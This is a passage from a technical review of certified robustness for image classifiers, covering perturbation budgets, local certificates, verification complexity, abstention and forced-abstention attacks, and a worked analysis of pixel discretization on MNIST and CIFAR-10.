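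No pixel changes by more than 3% of its range at this budget, so many of these digits were probably ambiguous to begin with. Afzal and colleagues therefore tried a more lenient condition, which lets the network output any label that the stand-in classifiers give the original image. Of the 993 images, the number that passed rose from 294 to 307. They conclude that ordinary local robustness can be too conservative, and it clearly can be for individual ambiguous images. But the lenient condition barely changed the overall result, because the verifier usually found another counterexample that was a real error.

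A single ε for the whole dataset is also a crude choice. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with four points in the plane. Two are on the left at heights 0.9 and 1.1, and two are on the right at heights 0.9 and 2. In each pair, the upper point has one label and the lower point the other. No classifier can satisfy R at both left-hand points with a budget above 0.1. With a budget just below 0.1, a classifier that switches labels at height 1 satisfies R at all four points. Its boundary passes only 0.1 from the lower right-hand point, although a boundary midway between the two right-hand points would be 0.55 from each.

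They propose giving each training example a budget equal to a fixed fraction, at most half, of its distance to the nearest example with a different label. With a fraction of one half, the budget is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. They also prove that, even when the classes are cleanly separated, setting a uniform budget slightly too high can make the most robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

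Setting a separate budget for each example avoids contradictory requirements within the dataset, but it has the same weakness as the separation measurements: the nearest example of another class may be far away only because nobody collected a closer one. The budget also depends only on the data, while an attacker has no reason to make smaller changes to an image because it lies near another class.

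### Whether attackers make small changes

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge two objections to the norm-bounded attacker. The first is that the model is too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small. The second is that it is too strong, because it lets the attacker set every input value independently, which requires complete control over what reaches the classifier. Their examples of security failures illustrate the first objection. Eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make vehicles misread stop signs are all visible objects, and someone wearing printed glasses doesn't have to keep each pixel within 8 levels of its original value.

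Cullen and colleagues make the same point using rotations and shifts, which ordinary ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover. They add that a radius means little without context, because a certified distance of 2 could include all the other images in one dataset and none in another. They also consider many current certificates too small to exclude even changes that nobody would notice.

Mangal and colleagues track the field's progress on several image datasets at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, this budget lets an attacker change one colour value by up to 36 levels, or at most 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one level each.

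Mangal and colleagues have two replies. The first is that methods developed for balls carry over to other sets, because researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and bound the angle. DeepG, for example, passes its enclosed set of images to an ordinary verifier. The second is that nobody can define general similarity of meaning precisely enough for a proof. Researchers could use a second neural network to check whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make the certificate worthless.

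Tramèr and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a distance always placed an image closer to images with the same true label than to images with a different one. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify every new image perfectly, by choosing the class of the nearest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem. Mangal and colleagues treat the lack of a precise alternative as a reason to keep using ℓp balls, while Tramèr and colleagues conclude that any simple norm will misjudge some images.

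Both are right that similarity is hard to define in general, but rotations up to 30°, patches of 5 × 5 pixels and listed synonyms can be defined as precisely as a ball. When the likely attack is a sticker, the difficulty of defining similarity is no reason to certify a ball of small changes to every pixel instead of a patch.

Cullen and colleagues cite the defence by Mangal and colleagues only in passing, but they answer the milder claim that a partial guarantee is better than none. They fear that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections, so a true but narrow proof could make a system less safe. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees and do not measure how users of certified classifiers behave.

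### Failure in the ball as a warning

A small ball can still be useful if a failure inside it reveals a wider fault. Mangal and colleagues call ℓp robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and connect it to conceptual soundness, a model's tendency to rely on features that people would recognise as relevant. In their example, a network that has learned to associate tennis balls with dogs does well on most pictures of dogs but labels a cat with a tennis ball as a dog. Similarly, if a change that means nothing to a person flips a label, the network must depend on something it should ignore. They also cite studies that link ℓp robustness to better performance under other kinds of change, easier transfer to new tasks and predictions that are easier to interpret.

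Failing R in the ball is evidence that a classifier is faulty, but passing is only weak evidence that it is sound, as shown by the network whose output stayed constant while people saw a different digit. The requirement is minimal only if the true label is constant on the ball. If the ball is large enough to include inputs with a different true label, even a classifier that always agreed with people would fail R at some inputs.

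The images that Tramèr and colleagues made show that the 0.4 ball is too large for this purpose on MNIST. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is easier to justify. Afzal and colleagues used almost the same budget, 0.03, and found by hand checking that a person would reject the network's label for about 94% of the counterexamples. A network that fails R at that budget has therefore usually made a real mistake.

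## The local certificate: soundness, completeness and use

R is hard to check directly because it concerns every point of the ball. A certificate replaces it with a condition that is easier to establish. In the definition of Chen and colleagues, a predicate P is a local certificate if

P(x, y) implies R(x, y)

Whenever P(x, y) is true, the classifier outputs y on the whole ball around x. When P(x, y) is false, the classifier may or may not do so. The definition doesn't require P to be easy to compute, although a certificate that nobody can compute has no practical use.

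The three-pixel classifier has a simple certificate. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, neither of its scores can change by more than 3ε. Someone who knew only this would conclude that the margin shrinks by at most 6ε, and could use this predicate:

P(x, y) ≡ { F(x) = y and the margin at x is greater than 6ε }

P is a certificate because a margin greater than 6ε cannot reach zero inside the ball. It is stricter than necessary, since the margin shrinks by at most 4ε. At x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), where the margin is 0.03, P succeeds at every budget below 0.005, but the robust radius is 0.0075.

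The definition also admits a predicate that is false for every input, because an implication holds whenever its premise is false. Such a certificate never proves anything. R is also a certificate, since it implies itself, and it is the strongest one because any other certificate can be true only where R is true.

If P₁ and P₂ are certificates, "P₁ or P₂" is one too, because whichever is true implies R. A program can therefore try a fast certificate first and run a slower one only on the inputs where the fast one fails. "P₁ and P₂" is also a certificate, but it never succeeds on more inputs than P₁ or P₂ alone.

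The statement "a 100-step PGD attack finds no counterexample" is not a certificate, because it can be true at inputs where R is false if the defence masks its gradients.

### What a failed certificate means

P and R can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. The cautious certificate above produces three of them on a single input as the budget grows.

| P | R | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
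| true | true | ε = 0.004 | robust, and proven so |
| false | true | ε = 0.006 | robust, but the certificate is too weak to prove it |
| false | false | ε = 0.04 | not robust |
| true | false | none | forbidden by soundness |

A user who sees only that P is false cannot tell the second row from the third, so a failed certificate means "unknown". *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, likewise explains that a failure means either that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose to certify it. A stronger certificate may prove that the input is robust, while an attack that finds a counterexample proves that it is not.

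Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily varied images may be hard to fool, with no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, but those distances may be too small to be useful.

### A yes/no answer, a radius and a checkable proof

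Researchers use the word "certificate" for three different things. In the definition of Chen and colleagues it is a yes/no answer at a fixed budget. Brau and colleagues instead define it as a radius c(x), greater than zero, within which the classifier's output is stable. A radius is more informative, because it answers the question for every budget up to c(x). It becomes a certificate of R once someone also checks the label:

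P(x, y) ≡ { F(x) = y and c(x) ≥ ε }

Brau and colleagues describe a search that turns these answers into a radius by repeatedly halving the range in which the robust radius can lie. For the three-pixel image, suppose the search starts with 0 to 0.032 and uses a program that always answers correctly. The program returns "not robust" at 0.016 and 0.008, then "robust" at 0.004, 0.006 and 0.007. These five calls prove stability at 0.007 and rule it out at 0.008. If the program sometimes returns "unknown", the largest budget for which it returns "robust" is still a valid radius, though it may be far below the true one.

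The third meaning is a proof that other people can check. For the cautious certificate above, the proof consists of the margin and the limit on how fast each score can change, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. If a complicated program outputs only "robust", the recipient has to trust the program or run it again. A program that splits the problem into cases could write out every case and the inequality that settles it, for a simpler program to check. The list may be very long, for reasons from complexity theory.

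### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and complete if it declares every robust input robust. Each property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that always answers "robust" is complete. A program that runs PGD and answers "robust" if the attack fails is also complete, since no attack can find a counterexample where none exists, but it is not sound.

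Li and colleagues distinguish complete from incomplete methods by how they solve a minimisation problem, which is to find, for each wrong class, the smallest lead that the true class has over it anywhere in the ball. If all these minimums are positive, R is true. A method that computes the minimums exactly is complete, while one that computes only lower bounds is sound but usually incomplete. On the three-pixel image at ε = 0.006, the exact minimum is 0.03 − 0.024 = 0.006, which proves robustness, but the cautious certificate uses the lower bound 0.03 − 0.036 = −0.006, which is too low to prove it.

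*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) applies soundness and completeness to a radius. A radius is sound if every point within that distance of x gets the same label as x, and complete if every larger ball around x contains a point with a different label. A radius with both properties is the robust radius. (If the ball is closed, the points at exactly that distance must also have the same label as x.) Jin and colleagues then sort the methods into three kinds by the guarantees claimed for them.

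Exact methods return radii that are both sound and complete. For example, the exact ℓ2 radius of a linear classifier with two classes is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. For the three-pixel classifier, the score of A minus the score of B is w·x + b with w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −0.27. The formula gives a radius of 0.03/√6, or about 0.0122, the same as before.

Conservative methods return sound radii that may be too small. Jin and colleagues classify bound propagation, which tracks how far each value inside a network can move, as conservative. Approximate methods, such as randomised smoothing, use random samples, so their radii are sound only with a stated high probability. All three descriptions assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform.

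A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a budget, and returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". If the verifier is sound, the statement "the verifier returns 'robust' and F(x) = y" is a local certificate. A "not robust" result needs separate support, normally a counterexample.

Definitions of a complete verifier differ on whether it must produce a counterexample. Brau and colleagues require one whenever the input is not robust. Li and colleagues require only that a counterexample exist whenever the verifier outputs "not verified". Under either definition, a verifier that always finishes settles every case. If it is certain to find a counterexample when there is one, finishing without one proves that the output is stable.

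### Why complete verification is expensive

Most complexity results concern ReLU networks. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), so it passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network only multiplies by weights and adds between these units. Once we know which units are on (passing their number through) and which are off (outputting zero), the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

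Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

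In practice, a counterexample is a short proof that R is false. Anyone can measure its distance from x and run the classifier on it once. The theoretical argument needs more care, because a counterexample is a list of real numbers and might take too long to write down. Wurm therefore uses a different proof, which records whether each unit is on or off at the counterexample and which wrong class wins there. With this information, every remaining condition is a linear inequality:

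- each input value lies within ε of its original value
- the number entering each "on" unit is at least 0, and the number entering each "off" unit is at most 0
- the score of the named wrong class exceeds the score of the right one

Standard methods can quickly determine whether any input satisfies all of these conditions. If one does, a counterexample exists, and the checker can establish this without being given one.

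Robustness is the opposite claim, and proving it the same way would require ruling out every on/off pattern that can occur inside the ball. A network with 30 units has up to 2³⁰ patterns, about a billion, and one with 300 units has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers eliminate many patterns together, but no known method always produces a short proof. Wurm shows that deciding robustness in the ℓ∞ norm is co-NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems for which every "no" answer has a short proof. If every robust input also had a short proof, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

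Authors often say loosely that "verification is NP-complete", which does not distinguish between finding one bad point and showing that none exist. The word "certificate" adds to the confusion because complexity theorists use it for any short proof. Wurm, for example, uses it for evidence that a network is *not* robust.

According to Li and colleagues, unless P = NP, no method that runs in polynomial time (quickly, in the sense above) can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius. For example, any such method designed to certify at least 1% of the true radius would fail to do so for some networks and inputs. Some fast sound methods do well on many networks, but each must certify a radius far below the true one on others.

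These are worst-case results about arbitrary networks, and many particular networks have short proofs of robustness. In practice, verifying a network as it stands can still be slow and inconclusive. Mangal and colleagues cite a 2021 verification competition in which leading verifiers could need up to five minutes per image to reach a result on at most 80% of images, for a small network that had already undergone adversarial training.

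Mangal and colleagues think it is better to train the network and choose the certificate together. They cite a proof that, if inputs of different classes lie at least 2ε apart, some function satisfies R on all of them and has a robust radius equal to its margin divided by a known constant. A trivial check is then complete for that function. The proof establishes only that such a function exists. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that a network may need extra capacity to approximate it and that training may not find it.

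### Certifying an input that may already be altered

On a test set, researchers have the original input x and its label y, so they can ask whether P(x, y) is true. A deployed classifier receives an unlabeled input x′ that an attacker may already have altered, and it has no access to the original x.

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) calls these offline and online certification. Offline results predict a system's performance only if its later inputs come from the same distribution as the test data, and an attacker can ensure that they do not. Online certification computes a new certificate for each input, so it does not depend on that assumption.

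Without a label the system cannot check R, but it can check stability around x′. Mangal and colleagues formalise this as a classifier with an extra output, ⊥, which means that it abstains:

F⊥(x′) = F(x′) if a sound check proves that F is stable within ε of x′, and ⊥ otherwise

They prove that an attacker limited to a budget of ε cannot get a changed label past this check:

1. The attacker moved the original x by at most ε, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
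2. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in the ball of radius ε around x′.
3. F has the same output on that whole ball, so F(x) = F(x′).

The system therefore gives the output it would have given on the original. This conclusion does not require knowing x, because the check covers every input that could have been the original. It also does not require the classifier to be robust at x. If changing x to x′, a change of at most ε, turns the output from A to B, the ball around x′ still contains x, whose output is A. The output is then unstable around x′, so a sound check makes the system abstain.

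Mangal and colleagues state their conclusion as "x is not an adversarial example", which is true in the prediction-change sense. A stable prediction can still be wrong. The check also does not detect tampering, since an altered image passes whenever the change does not affect the output.

Step 2 fails when the attacker's options are not symmetric, as with the PDF detector whose attacker could add keywords but not remove them. The system then has to check the changes that would undo an attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) calls the set of possible originals the inverse ball. If S(x) contains everything the attacker can make from x, the inverse ball of x′ contains every x for which x′ is in S(x). For an attacker who only inserts words into a text, it contains the texts made by deleting words from x′. A proof of stability under further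 insertions would not cover the original, because the original is shorter than x′.

The check runs on every input, so it also has to be fast. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that randomised smoothing may need 2,000 runs of the network per image. They replace the check with a faster test that sometimes approves an input whose prediction an attack has changed. They tune the test on sample inputs to keep the average share of such errors on future inputs below a chosen limit. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a radius of 0.14 and a limit of 5%, this cut the number of runs from 2,000 to 51 and the share of images approved from 70.06% to 56.11%. Because the faster test can make these errors, it is not a local certificate. Its guarantee holds only on average over inputs and may fail for a particular class or group, so the test is poorly suited to uses where one wrong approval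 would be serious.

### Forced abstentions and the 2ε condition

An attacker who cannot change the system's answer may still be able to make it abstain. Suppose the budget is 0.005. The three-pixel image has a robust radius of 0.0075, so the classifier outputs A throughout the ball of radius 0.005 around it, and a complete check succeeds. The attacker instead submits x′ = (0.195, 0.495, 0.905), where A scores 1.185 and B scores 1.175. The output is still A, but the margin falls to 0.01 and the robust radius to 0.0025, so the check at 0.005 fails and the system abstains.

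Stability at twice the budget prevents this. Suppose F is stable within 2ε of x, and let x′ be any input within ε of x. For every point z within ε of x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε + ε = 2ε

So z lies in the larger ball around x, and F(z) = F(x). x′ also lies in that ball, so F(x′) = F(x), and F is stable within ε of x′. In the example, lowering the budget ε to 0.003 satisfies the condition, because 2ε is then 0.006. The most damaging x′ still has a margin of 0.018 and a radius of 0.0045.

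No smaller ball would be enough. If some z within 2ε of x has a different label, the point halfway between x and z lies within ε of both. Its ball contains two labels, so an attacker who submits that point forces even a complete check to fail. (If pixels can take only whole-number levels, the exact midpoint may not be available.) For a correctly classified original and a complete check at ε, the robust radius therefore determines what an attacker can achieve:

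| Robust radius of the original | System's output on the original | Worst an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| below ε | abstains | make the system abstain |
| between ε and 2ε | correct label | make the system abstain |
| above 2ε | correct label | nothing |

An incomplete check needs an even larger margin. At ε = 0.003 the cautious certificate requires a margin greater than 0.018, so it fails on the most damaging x′, even though the output is stable there. To succeed on every x′, the certificate needs a margin above 10ε at the original input, because the check requires more than 6ε and the attacker can remove up to 4ε.

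Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) demonstrated such attacks on leading certified defences in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They argue that every defence based on checking local robustness, even with a complete check, is over-cautious, because it rejects inputs that the classifier labels consistently with every valid input within ε. If published results show that 60% of test images are correct and certified at 8/255, an attacker with that budget cannot change the label of any of those images, but may still make an abstaining system reject many of them. To know how many would still get an answer, one needs the figure at 16/255.

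The harm done by a forced abstention depends on what handles the input next. If a person reviews it, the attacker wastes that person's time and may overwhelm them. If a weaker program takes over, the attacker has chosen which program makes the decision. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* treats the abstain option as a target, because an attacker who triggers it constantly makes the main model useless and leaves the system running on its fallback.

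### The dispute over certification and security

Cullen and colleagues warn in a 2025 position paper that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main formal claim is that a certificate at a received input does not show whether someone has attacked that input. The certified label may be right or wrong, and an adversarial example can itself have a certificate. They also describe a useless classifier that gives every input the same label with the same confidence, and so has a certificate at every input.

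This is compatible with the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, which rules out adversarial examples among certified inputs, because the theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the budget ε. Suppose an attacker moves the three-pixel image by 0.02 in the worst direction. The margin of A falls from 0.03 to −0.05, so the output becomes B, with a robust radius of 0.0125. A check at ε = 0.01 succeeds and the system accepts the wrong label. This attack is possible only because the attacker moved the image twice as far as the budget allows. Cullen and colleagues agree that the prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to respect the certified norm and radius. In a real system nobody enforces that limit, and the system cannot measure how far an input has moved because it never receives the original.

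The uninformative classifier is a weaker objection, because a labelled test set exposes it immediately: R is false wherever its fixed label is wrong.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, and conclude that only people with trusted access to a model should see them. An attacker who knows the certified radius around an input can skip the points inside it and start searching further out. A sound guarantee still holds inside the ball when the attacker knows the radius, so publishing it helps only attackers who can go beyond it. Even if the radius is hidden, a system that abstains when the check fails reveals whether the check succeeded each time it responds.

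Cullen and colleagues consider the reply that certification researchers build these tools for technical users and cannot be responsible for what everyone else expects. They answer that people without technical knowledge will also hear about the guarantees and may overestimate them. Mangal and colleagues had made the opposite case two years earlier, arguing that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the latest defence. Their argument holds for attackers who stay within the budget, but it leaves two of the practical problems unsolved: attackers who exceed the budget, and attackers who only want the system to stop answering.

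## A certificate worked through: pixel discretization on MNIST

Rounding the colours of an image did little to protect a network on CIFAR-10. It works much better on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, and Chen and colleagues proved this for small perturbation budgets. Their certificate requires only the triangle inequality and a list of images to check. They did the work in 2018 and published it at an IEEE security conference in June 2019.

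The pixel discretization defence has a preprocessing step T that replaces each pixel with the nearest value from a short list of codewords. A network F, called the base model, then classifies the result.

Simple rounding spaces the codewords evenly, regardless of the images. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with single-pixel images, where one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to codewords 0 and 1 turns every image into 1, so the classes become indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues therefore choose codewords at values where many pixels in the training images cluster. Two codewords are enough for MNIST. With them, an adversarially trained network classifies 98.17% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 98.40% without rounding. The examples below use codewords of exactly 0 and 1.

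### From the ball to a finite list of images

Suppose a grey pixel has the value v and its nearest codeword is c*. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change v by at most ε. By the triangle inequality, the changed pixel is then:

- at most |v − c*| + ε away from c*
- at least |v − c| − ε away from any other codeword c

If the second number is larger than the first, c* is still closer than c, so T cannot output c. The only codewords the attacker might reach are therefore those in the set

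C(v) = { c : |v − c| ≤ |v − c*| + 2ε }

For a whole image x, let S(x) be the set of all images made by choosing one codeword from C(v) for each pixel. Whatever image the attacker picks from the ball, T turns it into a member of S(x). This gives the certificate:

P(x, y) ≡ { F(z) = y for every z in S(x) }

If P is true, every image in the ball becomes a member of S(x), and F assigns the label y to every member, so R(x, y) is true for the complete system. The ball contains infinitely many images, but S(x) is finite, so a program can check P by running the base model once on each member of S(x), without access to the model's weights.

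The example is a three-pixel image, (0.10, 0.45, 0.95), with a budget of 0.1. A codeword is reachable from a pixel v if its distance from v is at most |v − c*| + 0.2.

| Pixel | Distance to 0 | Distance to 1 | Limit | Reachable codewords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |

Only the middle pixel can switch, so S(x) has two members, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

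Whether P is true now depends on the base model. The classifier from the earlier sections scores A as x₁ + 2x₂ and B as x₃ + 0.27. It labels (0, 0, 1) as B, by 1.27 to 0, and (0, 1, 1) as A, by 2 to 1.27, so P is false for both labels. If the score for A is x₁ + x₂ instead, the classifier labels both images B, by 1.27 to 0 and 1.27 to 1, so P(x, B) is true.

These two base models also show that rounding can increase or reduce the robust radius. For the one with x₁ + x₂, rounding increases the radius at this image from about 0.22 to 0.4, because the prediction then cannot change until the first pixel reaches 0.5. For the original classifier, rounding reduces the radius from 0.055 to 0.05. Moving the middle pixel past 0.5 changes the base model's input for that pixel from 0 to 1, so T magnifies a change of 0.05 into a change of 1.

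### A tie at the edge of the ball

The definition of C(v) above uses "at most" (≤). Chen and colleagues print it with "less than" (<), which makes the certificate unsound at one point.

Consider the image (0.10, 0.40, 0.95) with the same budget of 0.1 and the original toy classifier. The middle pixel is 0.4 from codeword 0 and 0.6 from codeword 1, and the limit is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The printed definition requires a distance strictly less than the limit, so it excludes codeword 1. S(x) then has a single member, (0, 0, 1), which the base model labels B, so P(x, B) is true.

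But the ball is closed, so the attacker can raise the middle pixel by exactly 0.1, to 0.5. That value is equally far from both codewords, and Chen and colleagues' rule for two-level rounding maps it to 1. The base model receives (0, 1, 1) and outputs A. P is therefore true and R is false, which is the one combination that soundness forbids.

Replacing "less than" with "at most" puts codeword 1 back into the set and repairs the certificate under any tie rule. The published proof already assumes this version, since it treats every excluded codeword as strictly further away than the limit. The change makes the certificate slightly more conservative on the other side of the midpoint. A pixel of 0.6 can also reach 0.5, where the rule still maps it to 1, but the repaired set also includes 0.

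A pixel value of 0.4 is ordinary in MNIST, where it is level 102 of 255. The value 0.5 lies halfway between levels 127 and 128, so an attacker who has to submit a normal image file cannot create the tie. R allows any real number in the ball, so the error is still a flaw in the proof, but it probably has little effect on the percentages below. It matters only if an image has a pixel at exactly the wrong level and switching that pixel could change the base model's label.

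### When the certificate is complete

With two codewords and grey pixels, P is complete as well as sound, apart from ties.

To see why, take a pixel v below 0.5. Codeword 1 is in C(v) when 1 − v ≤ v + 2ε, which simplifies to v + ε ≥ 0.5. This holds exactly when the attacker can raise the pixel to the midpoint. The argument for pixels above 0.5 is symmetric. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each pixel independently, so the attacker can produce every combination of reachable codewords. If the base model mislabels any member of S(x), some image in the ball therefore discretizes to that member and is a counterexample.

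The certificate is no longer complete once there is a third codeword. Suppose the codewords are 0, 0.5 and 1, the budget is 0.3 and the pixel is 0.25. The attacker can raise the pixel to 0.55 at most, where the nearest codeword is 0.5. C(v) still includes codeword 1, because it is 0.75 away and the limit is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85. The certificate could therefore fail because of an image that no attacker can produce. An ℓ2 budget would cause a similar problem, since the attacker might be able to switch any one of several pixels but not all of them at once.

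### Results on 10,000 digits

Chen and colleagues computed the certificate for all 10,000 MNIST test images. With two codewords, S(x) has 2ᵐ members, where m is the number of pixels within ε of the midpoint. Each additional pixel in that range doubles the computation, so they set a limit on the size of S(x) and recorded "unable" for any image whose S(x) exceeded it.

| Budget ε | Largest S(x) checked | Certified | Wrong label found | Unable |
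|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.05 | 2³⁰ | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 2³⁰ | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 2²⁶ | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 2²⁵ | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 2²⁵ | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 2²⁵ | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At ε = 0.10 the result is strong. The system is provably robust on 96.43% of the test digits and provably not robust on 2.27%. Most of that 2.27% consists of digits that it misclassifies without any attack. Only the "unable" images are unsettled, so the true share of robust digits lies between 96.43% and 96.43% + 1.3% = 97.73%, ties aside. (This is the share in the test set; a claim about the whole distribution D takes a further statistical step.)

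Chen and colleagues cite 94.18% as the best certified figure at this budget at the time, from a more elaborate method by Kolter and Wong. The two percentages describe different classifiers, and the certificate by Chen and colleagues works only for a system that rounds its input. The comparison therefore shows that they had built a system with a higher certified share, but not that their method of proof was stronger in general. They also describe their method as more efficient, which needs qualifying because a limit of 2³⁰ allows about a billion runs of the base model for a single digit.

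The certified share falls sharply at budgets above 0.10. At a budget of 0.10, the attacker can switch pixels with values between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.30, the range widens to values between 0.2 and 0.8. Few MNIST pixels are grey, but a digit exceeds the limit of 2²⁵ if just 26 of its 784 pixels fall in the wider range, and 95.67% of digits exceed it. Part of the drop comes from the lower limit, which fell from 2³⁰ to 2²⁶ and then to 2²⁵ as the budget rose.

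The share with a wrong label also falls as the budget grows, from 2.27% at 0.10 to 0.02% at 0.30. Once R is false for a digit, it stays false at larger budgets, so nearly all of those digits must have moved into the "unable" column. At 0.30, the certified and unable shares add up to an upper bound of 99.98% on robustness accuracy, but the digits that failed at 0.10 lower it to 97.73%.

### The gap at a budget of 0.30

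Chen and colleagues also attacked the defence at ε = 0.30 with 100 steps of BPDA and measured an attack accuracy of 97.24%. They used several base models, so this figure is comparable with the certified 4.31% only if both come from the same system.

The row for ε = 0 shows which network was certified. With no perturbation budget, S(x) contains only the rounded image, so the certified share is the ordinary accuracy of the complete system. That share, 98.1%, agrees with the 98.17% accuracy of the adversarially trained network that produced the 97.24%. An ordinary network with two codewords scored 98.81%, and versions retrained on rounded images scored 99.12% and 99.29%.

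The true share of robust digits at 0.30 therefore lies between 4.31% and 97.24%. The certificate rules out little of the range, and the upper end depends on how strong the attack was.

Of the digits that Chen and colleagues managed to check, about 97% passed at ε = 0.20 and more than 99% at ε = 0.30. A digit gets checked only if it has few grey pixels, which gives the attacker few pixels to switch. These are the easiest digits to defend, so their success rate may not carry over to the others.

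Rounding seems to help on MNIST even at a budget of 0.30. It raised the accuracy under attack of the adversarially trained network from 92.62% to 97.24%, and that of an ordinary network from 0% to 75.3%. The figures with rounding come from BPDA, so they are better evidence than plain PGD results would be, but they are still upper bounds on robustness accuracy. The paper's introduction claims a formal certification that discretization on datasets like MNIST is robust against any attack, but the certificates support that claim for most digits only up to a budget of 0.15.

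### Why separated pixels matter

Chen and colleagues explain the success on MNIST with a theorem about idealised images. Each image starts as a pattern in which every pixel is one of a few true codewords that are at least Γ apart. Noise then moves each pixel by at most Γ/8. Suppose the defender's codewords lie within ν of the true ones, the base model withstands changes of up to ν, and the true codewords are far enough apart. By the theorem, the complete system then withstands changes of up to 5ν.

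An example with true codewords at 0 and 1 shows where a factor of five can come from. The defender's codewords are off by at most 0.0625. Noise can raise a black pixel to 0.125, and codeword errors can lower the switching point from 0.5 to 0.4375. The attacker still has to move the pixel by at least 0.3125, five times 0.0625, to switch it. For smaller changes, T outputs a value within 0.0625 of the true codeword, an error the base model can handle.

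MNIST does not satisfy these assumptions. In the example, they allow no clean pixel between 0.125 and 0.875, yet almost every real digit has at least 26 pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. The theorem explains why rounding works when pixel values are well separated, but a guarantee for a real digit requires checking that digit's S(x).

### Why the method fails on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 training photographs contain about 4 million distinct colours. Chen and colleagues plotted samples of these colours and found no clear gaps separating them into clusters. Their density-based method chose codewords along the line from black through grey to white. These codewords represent strong colours poorly, and many pixels lie close to a point where the assigned codeword changes.

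To measure the difference between the datasets, they counted the distinct images that T can output as the input ranges over the ball. They took the logarithm of this count, with the number of codewords as the base, and divided the result by the number of pixels.

- **MNIST**, with 2 codewords and 784 pixels, has a median of about 0.06. Since 0.06 × 784 is about 47, the median digit has 2⁴⁷ reachable images, or about 140 trillion.
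- **CIFAR-10**, with 300 codewords and 1,024 pixels, has a median of about 0.27. Since 0.27 × 1,024 is about 276, the median photograph has 300²⁷⁶ reachable images, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸³.

The paper's text gives the MNIST count as 47, but under its own formula 47 is the number of pixels that can switch, so the count is 2⁴⁷ images. A program could check 47 images instantly, but 2⁴⁷ is over 100,000 times the largest set that Chen and colleagues were willing to check. A median of 47 switchable pixels fits the certificate results only for budgets above 0.15, since at 0.15 fewer than a third of digits had more than 26.

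On CIFAR-10, the median size of S(x) is what it would be if every pixel had between four and five reachable codewords. That is too large to list, and Chen and colleagues report certified shares only for MNIST.

A system with a large S(x) can still be robust, because the base model might give every member the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second premise, that an ordinarily trained network has a tiny robust radius at most inputs. The ball around a photograph is then full of small regions with different labels, and with so many reachable images, at least one will probably fall in a region with a wrong label. This argument is plausible but not a proof, and it does not apply to a base model that is already robust.

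Using fewer codewords leaves fewer reachable images but also discards information that the classifier needs. An early version of the paper has figures for this trade-off on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs, at a budget of 2 colour levels. The retrained networks learned from rounded images without adversarial training.

| Codewords | Accuracy, original network | Attack accuracy, original network | Accuracy, retrained | Attack accuracy, retrained |
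|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rounding | 96.2% | 3.0% | – | – |
| 300 | 91.3% | 7.6% | 94.4% | 20.5% |
| 50 | 67.7% | 12.5% | 89.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 15.9% | 68.5% | 46.7% |

Retraining reduces the trade-off, but no row combines high accuracy with high attack accuracy. With an adversarially trained base model and a budget of 8 levels, using 300 codewords raised attack accuracy only from 45.6% to 46.9%, a difference of 13 photographs.

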